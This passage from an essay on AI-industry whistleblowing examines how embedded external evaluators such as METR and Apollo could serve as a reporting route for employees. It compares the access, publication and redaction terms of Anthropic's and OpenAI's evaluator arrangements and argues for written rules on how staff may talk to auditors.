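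### Evaluators as a reporting route

An embedded evaluator can look for the missing test without relying on the tester's word. That could raise q a good deal, depending on what the evaluator can see, whom it can talk to in private, and what it can publish.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, is fairly generous on the first and last of these. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted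 material. If the tester worked at Anthropic and METR confirmed her account, the company couldn't stop METR from publishing that finding.

METR has no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The last restriction may matter to whistleblowers, because if a tester complains internally and the company's lawyers investigate, some of what the lawyers write will probably be privileged. METR might then be able to see the test but not how the company handled the complaint about it.

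Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in that tier for now. An insider would therefore need to know an evaluator's tier to judge what talking to them might achieve.

OpenAI's first experiment with embedded evaluators gave insiders much less. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. But someone accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.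 OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the redactions.

It was a short technical trial that nobody had designed to receive complaints. Even so, an employee with a concern would have had trouble speaking privately with either researcher, and the public might never have learned the result. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

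OpenAI's agreements of 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, go further. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Under a rule that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

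There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken and a published rumour could do real damage. But one of its two routes is much riskier for the tester. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that a test is missing, OpenAI learns that someone mentioned it, and only six people could have. If she tells Apollo where to look, and Apollo finds the test during its normal work, her name need not come up. A careful evaluator would use the second route whenever it could, and tell employees in advance which one it planned to use.

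Evaluators also have to keep the tester's identity secret inside their own organisations. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. These limit how many staff know any given piece of information, which should make an accidental leak less likely. However, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public AI models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

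The employer's own systems are probably a greater danger. METR's staff at Anthropic use company hardware, as both evaluators did in OpenAI's pilot, so a message to one of them may pass through systems the company can search. An employee may therefore have to choose between an approved channel that the employer can read and a private one that may get her fired, such as the Signal chats OpenAI objected to. The company could solve this problem by approving a private channel.

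METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would work best as a routine, because interviewing only volunteers would make volunteering a reason for suspicion. If evaluators speak alone with everyone on a 40-person team, nobody can tell from the calendar who raised a concern.

### Written rules for talking to evaluators

Hindustan Times reports that Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can interact with auditors. Turner, Scorah and Koch quote OpenAI's statement that he and his colleagues mishandled information "outside established company procedures". The remaining staff can't tell from that statement what they may say to an evaluator.

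A useful rule would specify what the tester may share, through which channels, and what will happen if she makes an honest mistake. It would also help her to know whether the evaluator will name its sources to the company. If companies published these rules, job applicants could compare them.

A sharing rule's default matters more than its length. Anthropic's rule for METR favours sharing everything except a few listed categories, so a METR tester can check whether her concern falls into one of them, and a missing cyberattack test apparently doesn't. If a company instead let her share only topics a manager had approved, she would have to ask the manager, who might be the person who left out the test.

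According to The Straits Times, companies worry that evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. Some evaluators do work with several developers. Clear exclusions reduce that risk without closing the channel. No list will cover every case, but the independent adviser suggested earlier could deal with borderline questions.

Staff might also have doubts about a written rule, because it would make a breach easier to prove. Employees could no longer plausibly excuse some awkward conversations as they can now. But the rule would limit the company's freedom to act too. If the company fired a critic for breaking a published rule that her colleagues broke every week, they would all know it was enforcing the rule selectively.
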